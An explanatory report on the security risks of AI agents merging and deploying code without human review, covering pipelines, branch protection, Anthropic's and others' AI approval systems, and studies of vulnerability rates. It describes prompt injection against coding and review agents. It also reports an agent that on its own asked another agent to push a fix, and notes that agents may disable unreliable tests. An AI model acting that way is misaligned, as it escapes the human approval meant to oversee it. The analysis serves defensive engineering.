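# Security risks of letting AI agents merge and deploy code without human review

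## How code reaches production and what human review does

In an unattended pipeline, no person approves or rejects a code change between the task that prompts it and its release to production, the live systems that customers use. A coding agent (an AI system that reads a repository, edits files, runs commands and submits changes by itself) writes the change. A review agent (an AI system that examines a proposed change and comments on it, blocks it or approves it) replaces the human reviewer, and automated tools deploy the approved change to the company's cloud servers. The risk depends on which safeguards relied on the human reviewer.

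Much of the process of releasing code was automated before coding agents came into wide use. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool Meta uses to release its software. Among Meta's pipelines for services that run in containers, which are packages of a program and what it needs to run, 97% deployed with no manual step: 55% released every change as soon as it passed its tests, and 42% followed a fixed schedule, mostly daily or weekly. In early 2018, only 12% of services were fully automated. Amazon works in a similar way. A June 2020 article by its engineer Clare Liguori, which Amazon's cloud arm sent to the US standards institute NIST (AWS, 2021), calls code review "the last manual review and approval" that a change receives from an engineer before production. Letting an AI agent approve changes removes the one human decision that earlier automation had left in place.

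### From the task to the pull request

A small repair might start when customers of an online shop complain that the login page rejects correct passwords that contain an accented letter. An employee writes this up as a task and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent opens the repository (the store of the program's code and its history), finds the faulty lines, rewrites them and adds a test.

To do this, the agent needs a credential that lets it read the code and send back a changed copy. If it uses the developer's login, it can do everything the developer can. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of recommended controls for coding agents, advises against sharing the developer's login when an agent connects to outside tools and data, and recommends giving each connection its own credential with narrow rights. *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), from the code-hosting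 company GitLab, also recommends linking every agent's identity to the person who requested the work and having the system check the rights of both before it grants access.

Some controls can stop a bad change this early. A sandbox, or sealed-off working environment, can keep the agent from writing to the main copy of the code. AWS warns that an agent with one bug to fix may also rearrange nearby code or switch off an unreliable test, so a specification that a person has reviewed can state which behaviour must stay the same.

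Attackers can also exploit what an agent reads. In prompt injection, someone plants text where an AI system will read it, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. That text could be in a customer's complaint or on a web page, since both come from outside the company. AWS ranks prompt injection first in severity among seven risks, and recommends that an agent exposed to such material have read-only access.

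When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase. The change needs to pass checks and receive approval before it can be merged into the codebase. At this point, the live login page is still the old one.

### Automated tests

The pull request triggers continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), the automation that tests, builds and deploys each change. A test machine runs the shop's existing tests and the new one. Scanners search the change for passwords left in the code, known dangerous patterns and outside components with published vulnerabilities. The CI/CD system reports each result to the code-hosting platform using its own token, and the platform displays the result as a status check.

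A failed check blocks a change only if the repository's administrators have made that check compulsory. Even compulsory checks have gaps. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, any person or program with write access can set a check's state on GitHub unless an administrator has tied the check to one named app, and a skipped check counts as satisfied. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test. The new test may confirm that accented passwords now work, while no test covers a wrong password that the rewritten comparison accepts.

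### Review and merge

Usually, a second developer with write access compares the old and new lines side by side, then approves the change or sends it back. To judge whether the change can be deployed safely, reviewers at AWS also consider whether it has enough tests, whether existing monitoring would reveal a fault, and whether the team could reverse it. A review agent does the same work under its own identity, but its approval allows a change to merge only if the platform counts it. Some platforms now count these approvals. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a fintech startup, cites a September 2026 GitHub notice that its Copilot review tool can approve pull requests.

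Branch protection makes approval a condition of merging, the step that adds a proposed change to the shared codebase. Its rules block a merge until the required approvals and checks are in place. On GitHub, administrators can require a certain number of approvals, or approval from whoever owns a particular part of the code, such as the login code. They can also have GitHub cancel an approval when new code is added after it, or require that someone other than the last person to add code approve the latest version. This last option enforces separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Without either option, an attacker can add code to a pull request that a reviewer has already approved. By default, none of these rules applies to administrators.

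A developer can merge a change manually, or the platform can merge it automatically once it meets every requirement. At AWS, the merge starts the release pipeline, and normally no engineer looks at the code again.

### Build and cloud deployment

A build service now compiles the code and packages it with the outside libraries it uses. These libraries are part of the software supply chain, which consists of the outside packages, tools, models and build services that a program depends on. The reviewer approved a few lines about passwords and probably never opened the libraries. At AWS, builds run without network access, and the pipeline signs the finished package. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, recommends keeping the signing key where only the CI/CD system can reach it. It also recommends that production reject any package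 without proof that it came through the proper steps, since an attacker could otherwise skip the review by deploying directly.

The last step uses a deployment credential, which is a key, token or cloud role that lets its holder change production. According to AWS's *Automate the entire deployment process*, the pipeline should carry out every stage, with manual approval as an optional gate, and people should have no access to the target environments. This guards against careless or dishonest employees, but it also means that anyone who can get code merged can use the pipeline's credential without holding it. Short lifetimes reduce the damage if a credential leaks. One open-source project at AWS uses credentials that last for a single job step, and it still requires manual approval before each release.

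The new login page reaches customers through a staged rollout, in which a company releases a change to a small share of servers or users first and then to more if nothing goes wrong. According to Liguori, AWS first deployed new code to a single machine or container, which typically served at most a tenth of the requests in its region. The pipeline waited at least an hour at this stage and at least 12 hours after deploying to the first region, so a typical change took four or five business days to go everywhere. An alarm for errors, slow responses or overloaded processors triggered an automatic return to the previous version.

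Such measures work well against ordinary faults. Grubic and colleagues report that 5.4% of deployments at Meta failed, and that most of those failures surfaced early, with little or no effect on production. But the alarms respond to malfunctions, so they may not go off for a login page that works for every customer but also lets in an intruder who knows its flaw.

### Four degrees of automation

The same repair can reach production with very different amounts of human involvement. Published scales divide this range differently. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence of what coding agents do, has five levels, from "Suggest" to "Unattended delivery". For security, four degrees of involvement are enough.

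| Degree | What AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Proposes code | Applies and approves every change |
| Human approval | Writes the change and opens the pull request | Decides whether it may merge |
| Selective AI approval | Also approves changes that the company's rules class as low-risk | Sets the rules and approves everything else |
| Full automation | Writes, approves, merges and deploys everything | Sets policy and inspects records afterwards |

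Security risks grow with automation because each increase removes a point where a person could reject a change. When AI only suggests code, a developer may still reject bad code from a misled system, but under full automation the same code can be live before anyone knows it exists.

Selective AI approval depends on sorting changes correctly by risk. The login fix is a few lines long and looks trivial, but it changes the code that controls who can log in. AWS accepts that automated checks alone may be enough for many low-risk changes but wants a person to examine security-sensitive ones. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) calls its top level "Fully Autonomous" but still sends high-risk parts of the code to a human reviewer, however confident the AI is, so the table would class it as selective AI approval. *Soei*'s highest level goes further and lets agents merge and deploy within a policy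 that people set. Under the proposal, an agent would automatically lose that freedom if its results got worse.

Merges without a human decision were rare in the one large count available. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests from GitHub repositories where developers used any of five AI coding tools. Automated accounts carried out 54 of the merges. A person had reviewed the change first in 33 of these, so at most 21, or 0.07% of all the pull requests, could have been merged without a human decision. However, more than nine in ten of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, so the count describes an earlier stage of the technology. The study also classified accounts as human or automated mainly by type and name, so it would count an agent working under its developer's login as a person.

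### Three jobs of human approval

A colleague who approves the login fix checks it for mistakes, prevents any one person or stolen account from changing the site alone, and can be held accountable for the decision. A machine may do one of these jobs without doing the others.

The case for replacing human reviewers with agents is strongest for finding mistakes. In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper without new experiments, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve all the usual goals of review (catching defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes) more cheaply than people can. He cites research at Microsoft that gives this some support, since style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent dominated the review comments. He also expects people faced with large amounts of AI-written code to approve it because it looks right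 and the tests pass. AWS warns of the same habit but recommends saving human attention for the changes that need judgment. A review agent does not tire, but it may not be independent of the agent that wrote the code, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. AWS therefore advises using a different model for the review where practical.

An attacker who steals a developer's password could hide a backdoor in a bug fix. Review guards against this by acting as what Spradlin and colleagues call multi-party authorization, which means nobody can submit a change alone. The attacker must get the code past a second person or take over a second account, which takes more effort and raises the chance of discovery. The protection fails if two insiders collude or if the attacker controls several accounts.

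Monperrus's four goals don't include this job, but it is central to SLSA's *Source*, part of a published framework of security levels for software. At the framework's highest level for source code, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change on a protected branch, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised. An organisation can make exceptions for a "trusted robot", which is automation whose identity and code no one can influence alone. The same test is sensible for a review agent, because if the stolen account can edit the agent's settings, the thief controls both approvals. Instructions hidden in the submitted code may also sway an AI reviewer, and Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against this.

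Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular change, from accountability, which is about who answers for the code once it is in the codebase. A team can remain accountable for a change that none of its members endorsed. GitLab tells its customers that they are responsible for what enters their code, whether a person or an agent put it there. But without endorsement, no individual can explain why a change, such as a new login page, seemed safe. Monperrus grants that automated approval leaves an accountability gap when a change causes harm, and he would keep human approval for regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability. A recorded approval is weak evidence of careful review, though, because a thirty-second glance and a thorough reading look the same in the event records that Chung and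 Hassan used.

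## Pipelines in which AI can already approve AI-written code

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, already lets some AI-written code merge into its coding agent, Claude Code, without a person's approval. Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. Anthropic published the Claude Code team's description of its review process on 15 October 2026, and @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, summarised it. The process is a form of selective AI approval, in which the team's own system rates the risk of each change.

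The team took more than six months to reach this point. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu said that people reviewed everything at first. The team then dropped human review for certain files once it judged that the AI reviewer was catching every issue in them. By July 2026, Claude alone reviewed some changes to the product's "outer layers", while designated owners still approved every critical change to its core. This approach works better for ordinary bugs than for attacks, because the team can score a reviewer only on issues that someone eventually found, which would not include a well-hidden backdoor.

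### Before the merge

Most review on the Claude Code team now happens before a pull request exists. Engineers give Claude ways to check its own work, such as running the tests, building the program and taking screenshots to compare with the design. Another agent then reads the changed lines without having seen the conversation that produced them.

Security controls also apply this early. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, names a compromised or prompt-injected agent that introduces a malicious change as one of the threats the company designs against. Anthropic's developers now write code on remote virtual machines that can reach only approved internet addresses, so an agent that follows an attacker's instructions has few places to send stolen data. At the planning stage, a team may approve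 its own project's security assessment if Claude rates the launch as low-risk.

Once the pull request is open, the CI/CD system runs style and type checks, tests on every supported platform, and a build. Any failure blocks the merge. Several review agents look for bugs in parallel, comparing the change with the whole repository and the pull request's stated purpose. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only the findings with enough votes in favor. An automated security review runs separately. An open finding from either review blocks the merge until it is fixed or the discussion is closed with a stated reason.

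Voting reduces false alarms, but it can also discard a real flaw that only one agent noticed. Clinton argues that agents with narrow assignments do not share biases and blind spots, and that if an attacker compromises one, the others can catch its errors. Narrow assignments do make agents look for different things, but agents that all run on the same model may still share the weaknesses that AWS warns about.

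A classifier then reads the change and assigns it a risk level, which determines how many human approvals it needs. One kind of low-risk change is code added behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the new code on or off without another deployment.

| Risk level | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
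| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

Another classifier can require human review even when the risk level does not, and some parts of the code always require it. These safeguards matter because an attacker could avoid human review by disguising a harmful change as a minor one, like the login fix. New code behind a feature flag is already in the product but inactive, so a low risk rating is safe only if the attacker cannot also turn on the flag.

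The medium level includes powerful code such as the automatic updater, which delivers new versions to users' machines. A change to the updater needs only one approval, so if an agent wrote the change, the approver may be the only person involved. The team says it wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. This gives up much of the protection of multi-party authorization, because someone who stole one developer's account would only need to pass the automated checks.

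### From the merge to users

Approved changes enter a merge queue, which repeats every check against the latest version of the main code. This catches many cases in which two changes pass separately but break the product together. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, behind a feature flag. The public release then starts with a channel called "latest" and moves to one called "stable".

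The change's author and an engineer on weekly duty watch for incidents and reverts (changes that undo an earlier merge). They can switch off a flag at once or withdraw a faulty version. The team does not yet have a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that would require more human approvals when reverts or incidents increase. Its engineers want one before they allow more merges without human involvement. Until then, people have to notice a bad trend and tighten the rules themselves.

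Anthropic also checks automated approvals afterwards. According to Clinton, the company logs each one with the reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. The company also sends every agent's actions to its security monitoring system and treats agents as a possible insider threat. Sampling can reveal a pattern of bad approvals, but the code may already be live by the time someone reviews it. A human approval step can stop a change earlier. In one case at Anthropic, an agent decided on its own to ask another agent to push a fix, and a human approval step stopped the fix.

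People remain responsible for changes under a team rule, "You land it, you own it." Whoever merges a small or medium change normally fixes it if it fails. No one on the team has a complete picture of Claude Code, and the team thinks nobody needs one. Engineers instead ask Claude to explain unfamiliar parts of the code, so the person responsible for a failed change may depend on Claude to understand what went wrong.

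Other teams at Anthropic keep more human review. Clinton writes that entire codebases have strict human approval processes. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, quotes Anthropic's account of Scion, a system for storing and tracking code that seven people built and put into use in five months. Scion's engineers still review the intent of every change but no longer read every line. Such a review can stop a change that should not be made, but is less likely to catch a harmful line in a change with a sensible purpose.

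### What Anthropic's figures measure

Volume is a large part of Anthropic's case for automating review. Anthropic reports that the number of changes merged into its main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. Spending five minutes reviewing each of 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day. However, Claude Code has a separate repository, so these totals do not measure how many changes merged under the rules in the table.

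Anthropic reports that merged pull requests for Claude Code more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Anthropic sells AI review tools and these figures are self-reported, but they suggest that the larger volume did not bring a matching rise in visible failures.

These figures do not show that the number of failures fell. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, reverts would rise by 20%. The share could also fall for reasons other than better review, such as a higher proportion of simple changes or a habit of switching off faulty features and repairing them later. The team also tracks its incident rate, which guards against some of these errors.

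The revert figure has a more basic weakness as evidence about attacks. Engineers revert a change after they notice that it has broken something, and an attacker has good reason to make a malicious change work normally. A login page with a backdoor would count as a successful merge in Anthropic's statistics.

Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, had less favourable results, even for ordinary faults. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a similar increase in output. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and AI produced at least 82.6% of new code by June 2026. Incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes, which shows that the failure rate does not necessarily fall as output rises. The result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's headline figure, because Honeycomb counted incidents and Anthropic counted reverts.

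Anthropic's data on repeated reviews also give a reason not to rely on a single clean review. One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in one night. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so it was finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed within one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32. The change made review faster, but a reviewer that simply raised fewer objections would produce the same numbers.

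To check the reviewer's accuracy, the team tests it on past pull requests that caused incidents or needed reverting. They run this test every day and whenever they change the model, the tools or the instructions. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic's security staff also try to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers, which tests resistance to attack more directly, but Clinton does not give the results.

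### Claude Ship

Anthropic has turned parts of this process into a product. It first sold the reviewer as a tool that could only comment. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for a preview version, the tool's status check always ended with a neutral result, so it never blocked a merge. Reviews that crashed or timed out did not block merges either, and the tool skipped reviews once a customer reached its monthly spending limit. Teams that wanted to block merges had to write their own check based on the findings.

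Anthropic announced Claude Ship on 23 November 2026. The new service is in beta and adds the power to approve. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, it combines three agents with different powers:

- Code Review examines a pull request, verifies its own findings and posts them. Customers choose a quick, standard or deep review for each repository.
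- PR Steward edits the code to deal with failed checks, merge conflicts and reviewers' comments. After each edit, it explains how to undo the change. It cannot approve or merge.
- Claude Approvals approves a pull request if the customer's policy allows it, or requires a person's approval.

This arrangement uses separate agents to edit and approve code, so PR Steward cannot approve its own repairs. But the agents' judgments are not independent, because the same company supplies all three agents and Claude may also have written the original change.

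The customer's policy is a file in the repository, and it can base approval on Code Review's findings or on classifiers the team describes in ordinary language. Claude Approvals becomes active when the file appears on the repository's default branch. Anyone who can merge a change to that file can therefore alter which later changes need human approval, so the policy needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive code it covers. The instruction file for Code Review deserves similar care. An example in Anthropic's documentation tells the reviewer not to report anything on lock files, which record the exact versions of the outside packages a program uses. That avoids tedious comments, but it also excludes from the review's reports one place where a change to the software supply chain would show up.

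A developer can also start most of the process with a single command, "/ship". Claude then opens a pull request, reviews it and works through the comments and failed checks. Claude can merge the pull request only if the developer's permissions and the repository's branch protection allow it.

Anthropic gives an example of a routine change that took little human effort. After a customer misunderstood a page of technical documentation, a product manager asked Claude Tag, an agent that works inside Slack, whether anyone was already fixing it. Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found nothing that should block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the correction merged that evening. Because an error in such a page would do limited damage, the change was well suited to automatic approval but says little about how secure the system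 is.

ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode before they make Claude's approval a condition of merging. This lets a team compare Claude's decisions with those of its own reviewers at little risk. However, the comparison depends on the quality of the human reviews, and it will not reveal flaws that both Claude and the reviewers miss.

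Some of Anthropic's advice to customers is stricter than the Claude Code team's own practice. An Anthropic training course recommends giving every part of the code human owners, requiring their approval, and keeping their credentials away from agents. Under these settings, Claude's findings can inform a decision but cannot replace it.

### Approval tools at other companies

In September 2026, GitHub announced a public preview in which its Copilot reviewer can submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). The feature is off by default. Even with approvals off, every Copilot review assesses whether the change is ready, but this assessment does not count towards the merge requirements.

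Administrators can control the feature for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can restrict it to certain file paths. A company could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but require a person to approve changes to login code. Paths are easier to check than a classifier's judgment, because a file is either on the list or not. But a path is a crude measure of risk, since a harmless-looking settings file may control something important. If someone adds code after Copilot approves a change, GitHub cancels the approval.

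Smaller vendors offer similar products, such as the AI review tool cubic. Its documentation describes a trial mode that never submits a real approval and rules that leave sensitive files for people to review. By default, new set-ups do not automatically approve outside contributors' changes to public repositories. The tool treats bots that the team has enabled as trusted authors, although their changes must still meet the approval policy. An attacker who gains control of such a bot would therefore start with more trust than an outside contributor.

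Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built its own AI code review system because its engineers often waited hours for a first review. The system, described in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), uses up to seven specialised agents to check areas such as security, performance and compliance with the company's engineering rules. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. The system approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems. By April 2026 it had run on tens of thousands of proposed changes.

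Cloudflare describes the system's review as an initial pass, so an approval does not show that the code merged without human involvement. The coordinator also does not see or control which tools and files each specialist chooses. If a specialist overlooks a problem, the coordinator may have no finding to correct.

At Intercom, a customer-service software company, AI approves 19% of pull requests in place of a person, according to Clinton. The company's deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. That is encouraging evidence about reliability, but the downtime figure covers all of Intercom's changes, not just the automatically approved ones. Like Anthropic's revert rate, it also leaves out harmful code that causes no outage.

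### How often agents hold merge authority

These examples show that AI approval is possible, but not how common it is. In the mid-2025 data described earlier, at most 21 pull requests merged without a human decision. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with the coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, but automated accounts merged only 14 agent-started pull requests in the whole sample. Chung and Hassan point out that GitHub's automation could already approve and merge changes, so the low number reflects product defaults and companies' caution more than technical limits.

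The figure of 21 is an upper limit because GitHub's event records show which account carried out a merge, but not who decided to merge. A developer may have set GitHub to merge the change as soon as the tests passed, an administrator may have made a one-time exception to the usual rules, or a company's CI/CD system may have merged approved work under its own account. Each of these can leave the same record as an agent that acted on its own judgment. The repository's protection settings would help distinguish these cases, but only administrators can read them through GitHub's interface, so researchers cannot reconstruct them for thousands of old pull requests.

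Anthropic's figures on merges by AI also don't measure how much code goes live without a human decision, because an agent can carry out merges that people have authorised. Wu told Willison that an internal version of Claude Tag "lands" 65% of the company's product engineering pull requests. Clinton writes that it merges more than half of all Anthropic's code, while human engineers keep final approval.

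The records can also overstate human control. Among pull requests that people had started with OpenAI's coding tools, 76.6% were merged directly, with no recorded review. Chung and Hassan treat the account that merges a change as its approver. If Copilot gave the only required approval and a developer then merged the code without reading it, their method would count the change as approved by a human.

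## Flaws in AI-written code and what AI reviewers miss

Coding agents sometimes write vulnerable code by accident, and review agents miss some of it. When no human reviews the code, these two error rates largely determine how many of these flaws reach production. Researchers have measured both rates, but their results vary so widely that a figure means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

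### Vulnerabilities that agents write by accident

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents with people. It covers 37,623 pull requests to public GitHub repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. Five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened 33,596 of them. People opened the other 4,027, all in repositories where agents also worked. In the 8,933 pull requests that contained usable Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, Kraishan searched 1.35 million added lines for text patterns typical of eight classes of weakness.

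The agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than the people's to contain a suspicious pattern (2.9% versus 4.6%). Two classes of pattern accounted for most of the difference. Passwords and keys written directly into the code, where anyone who can read it can steal them, appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the people's. Instructions that run text as program code, which are dangerous if an attacker can influence the text, appeared in 0.2% and 0.8%, respectively. No class was significantly more common in the agents' code.

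The agents differed more from each other than they did, as a group, from people. The rate was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. But Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people, and a longer change has more room for a suspicious line. Per line of code, the difference between each agent and people was negligible. Claude Code's 9.5% is also based on only 241 pull requests.

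A pattern search doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit a line, and it finds only flaws that match a recognisable pattern in the code. If a page fails to check whether a user may see a document, there is no line to match. People also chose the agents' tasks and may have picked simple, well-defined ones. The study is good evidence that agents avoid some well-known careless coding practices, but not that their code is safer overall.

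Kraishan also found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests within 90 days of merging, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. Like Anthropic's revert figures, these count only problems that somebody noticed.

Agents do much worse in tests built around known vulnerabilities. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), from researchers at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks in seven languages. In each task, an agent fills in a function, writes a file or builds a program's source code from scratch. The instructions never mention security, and hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure.

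The six agents in the test wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1% of the tasks, and the others scored 16.4% to 24.7%. Since Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for at least 73.6% of the tasks, its code worked but was insecure for at least 48.5% of them. Such code could pass ordinary tests, like the faulty login page in the earlier example.

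The three-quarters figure can't be generalized to all AI-written code, because each task recreates a place where real software once had a vulnerability, and such places make up a small part of everyday programming. People wrote vulnerable code there too, so the result is weak evidence of whether agents do worse than people.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares code written by Claude and by people on 600 tasks. Claude's code contained a vulnerability in 30.2% of the tasks and human-written code in 22.7%. The gap was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C and not significant in Java. Claude's Python code was more likely to let outside input reach operating system commands, with 26 such findings against 8 for people. The researchers chose tasks that earlier AI models had found difficult, so the comparison may make AI look worse than it would on ordinary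 work.

Rates are even higher on other tasks. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, most of them now old, and found vulnerabilities in an average of 55.8% of the outputs. The rate was 87% for prompts about integer arithmetic. Results range from 2.9% to 55.8% depending on the tasks and on what counts as a flaw, so a company cannot assume that any of these figures applies to its own pipeline.

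*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how people respond when agents change security-related code. It drew on the same collection of agent pull requests as Kraishan, using a keyword search and a manual check to find 1,293 whose main purpose was security, such as repairing a vulnerability or correcting login rules. Of those no longer open, projects had merged 61.5%, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. People's security changes in the same repositories were merged 79.2% of the time. The agents' security changes stayed open for a median of almost four hours, against about seven minutes for their other pull requests, and drew more than twice as many comments.

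Much of the gap in merge rates between the agents' security changes and their other work comes from size. When Siddiq and colleagues compared pull requests with descriptions of similar length, security changes merged about as often as others in the short and medium groups, and less often only in the longest group (53.4% against 60.2%). The comparison with people's changes does not adjust for length.

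Of the 1,130 closed security changes, 435 were not merged. The study did not test whether the rejected code was vulnerable, and a project can reject a safe change because it is badly written or unwanted. A review agent that replaced the people in these projects would need to recognise any unsafe changes among the 435.

### How many flaws review agents find

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on bugs that had already got into real projects. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request it came from and gave the agents that pull request and the rest of the repository. They removed bugs that a reviewer could not have detected, which left 584 cases. The strongest systems found about a third of the bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

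This figure covers bugs of all kinds, so it does not measure security review specifically. It is consistent with Clinton's estimate of about a third for Anthropic's own automated review. Both figures are for bugs that had already escaped the checks in use at the time, and such bugs are probably harder to find than average.

Models find more vulnerabilities when asked specifically to look for them. According to the Berlin University Alliance, a workshop paper at the ARES 2026 security conference found that Claude Opus 4.6 detected about 63% of the vulnerabilities in the test, while MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.4 detected about 48%. Focused instructions generally worked better than open-ended ones. The models also raised many false alarms and sometimes gave different answers when the researchers repeated an analysis.

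In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) report that three AI models each detected around 80% of the vulnerabilities in a test set. The researchers took C, C++ and C# code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT, ran several scanners on it and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities by hand. GPT-4.1 found 46 of them, Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and GPT-5 found 44. The test was easier in one respect, because it included only flaws that a scanner had already flagged. The researchers also warn that the models may have learned from an earlier version of the paper, which was online before the test.

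The same study tested whether models are better at finding flaws in human-written code than in AI-written code. Of the 56 flaws, 25 were in code that developers had supplied and 31 were in code that AI had written.

| Reviewer | Flaws found in developers' code | Flaws found in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22 of 25 (88%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |
| GPT-5 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
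| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

Belozerov and colleagues conclude that all the models did slightly better on human-written code, but their figures show that Claude detected a higher share of the flaws in AI-written code. Together, the three models detected 83% of the flaws in human-written code and 81% of those in AI-written code, a difference that could easily be chance with so few flaws. The gap was much larger in their first experiment in October 2024, when GPT-4o found 80% of the flaws in developers' code and 45% of those in AI-written code. Neither experiment shows how well a current model reviews its own work, because the AI-written code came mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

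An AI reviewer can raise its detection rate by objecting to more code. According to *CR-Bench* (2026), review agents that stay precise risk missing critical vulnerabilities, while those that find more overwhelm developers with unhelpful comments. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, thinks AI tools have done better than expected at finding and patching complex vulnerabilities, but he calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

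In Belozerov and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four classes of weakness in a file containing a single harmless line that wrote a fixed message to an error log. The models also rewrote a function that was already safe. More elaborate instructions do not reliably prevent such false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its verdict and propose a fix can lead it to report more errors that do not exist.

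In an unattended pipeline, no developer can dismiss a false alarm, so the coding agent may edit sound code to satisfy the AI reviewer, and each edit could introduce a flaw. Fixing real flaws is also risky, because agents are not yet reliable at security repairs. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on identifying and repairing vulnerabilities in 353 tasks. The best combination of model and tools fully succeeded in 28.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 25%. Agents often made partial progress, which could leave a pull request that looks repaired but is still vulnerable. A change therefore needs a new review after every repair.

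In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports far fewer false alarms from its own code review tool, with its engineers marking less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the tool was introduced. In one case, the tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they would not have caught it.

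The example shows that the tool can notice things people overlook. But the announcement gives no detection rate, and we can't tell from the number of comments how many flaws the tool missed. The 1% figure may also be too low, since engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

A company can add a second review agent to catch flaws the first one misses, but this helps less if both overlook the same flaws. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are likely to do so because they share a design, training data and training goals. The paper's argument concerns an agent that writes code and another that reviews it, but it also applies to two reviewers.

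The effect has a simple formula. Suppose one reviewer misses a flaw with probability a and the other with probability b. Their misses have a correlation r, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for two reviewers with the same miss rate, 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is:

ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The first term is the chance that both miss the flaw if their errors are independent. The second is the added chance from correlated errors, which is proportional to r.

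Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a day, and 1% of them, or 100, contain a flaw. Each of its two reviewers misses 20% of flaws, and either can block a change. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the flaws, so 4 flawed changes get through each day. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, both miss an additional 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%, so 12 get through. One reviewer alone would let 20 through. The correlation therefore halves the benefit of adding the second reviewer, from 16 extra flaws caught each day to 8.

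A miss rate of 20% is optimistic compared with the results on CR-Bench-v2, where even the best systems missed about two-thirds of the bugs. The table shows how many flawed changes would pass review each day at each rate.

| Correlation between misses | Each reviewer misses 20% | Each reviewer misses two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 4 | 44 |
| r = 0.5 | 12 | 56 |
| r = 1 | 20 | 67 |

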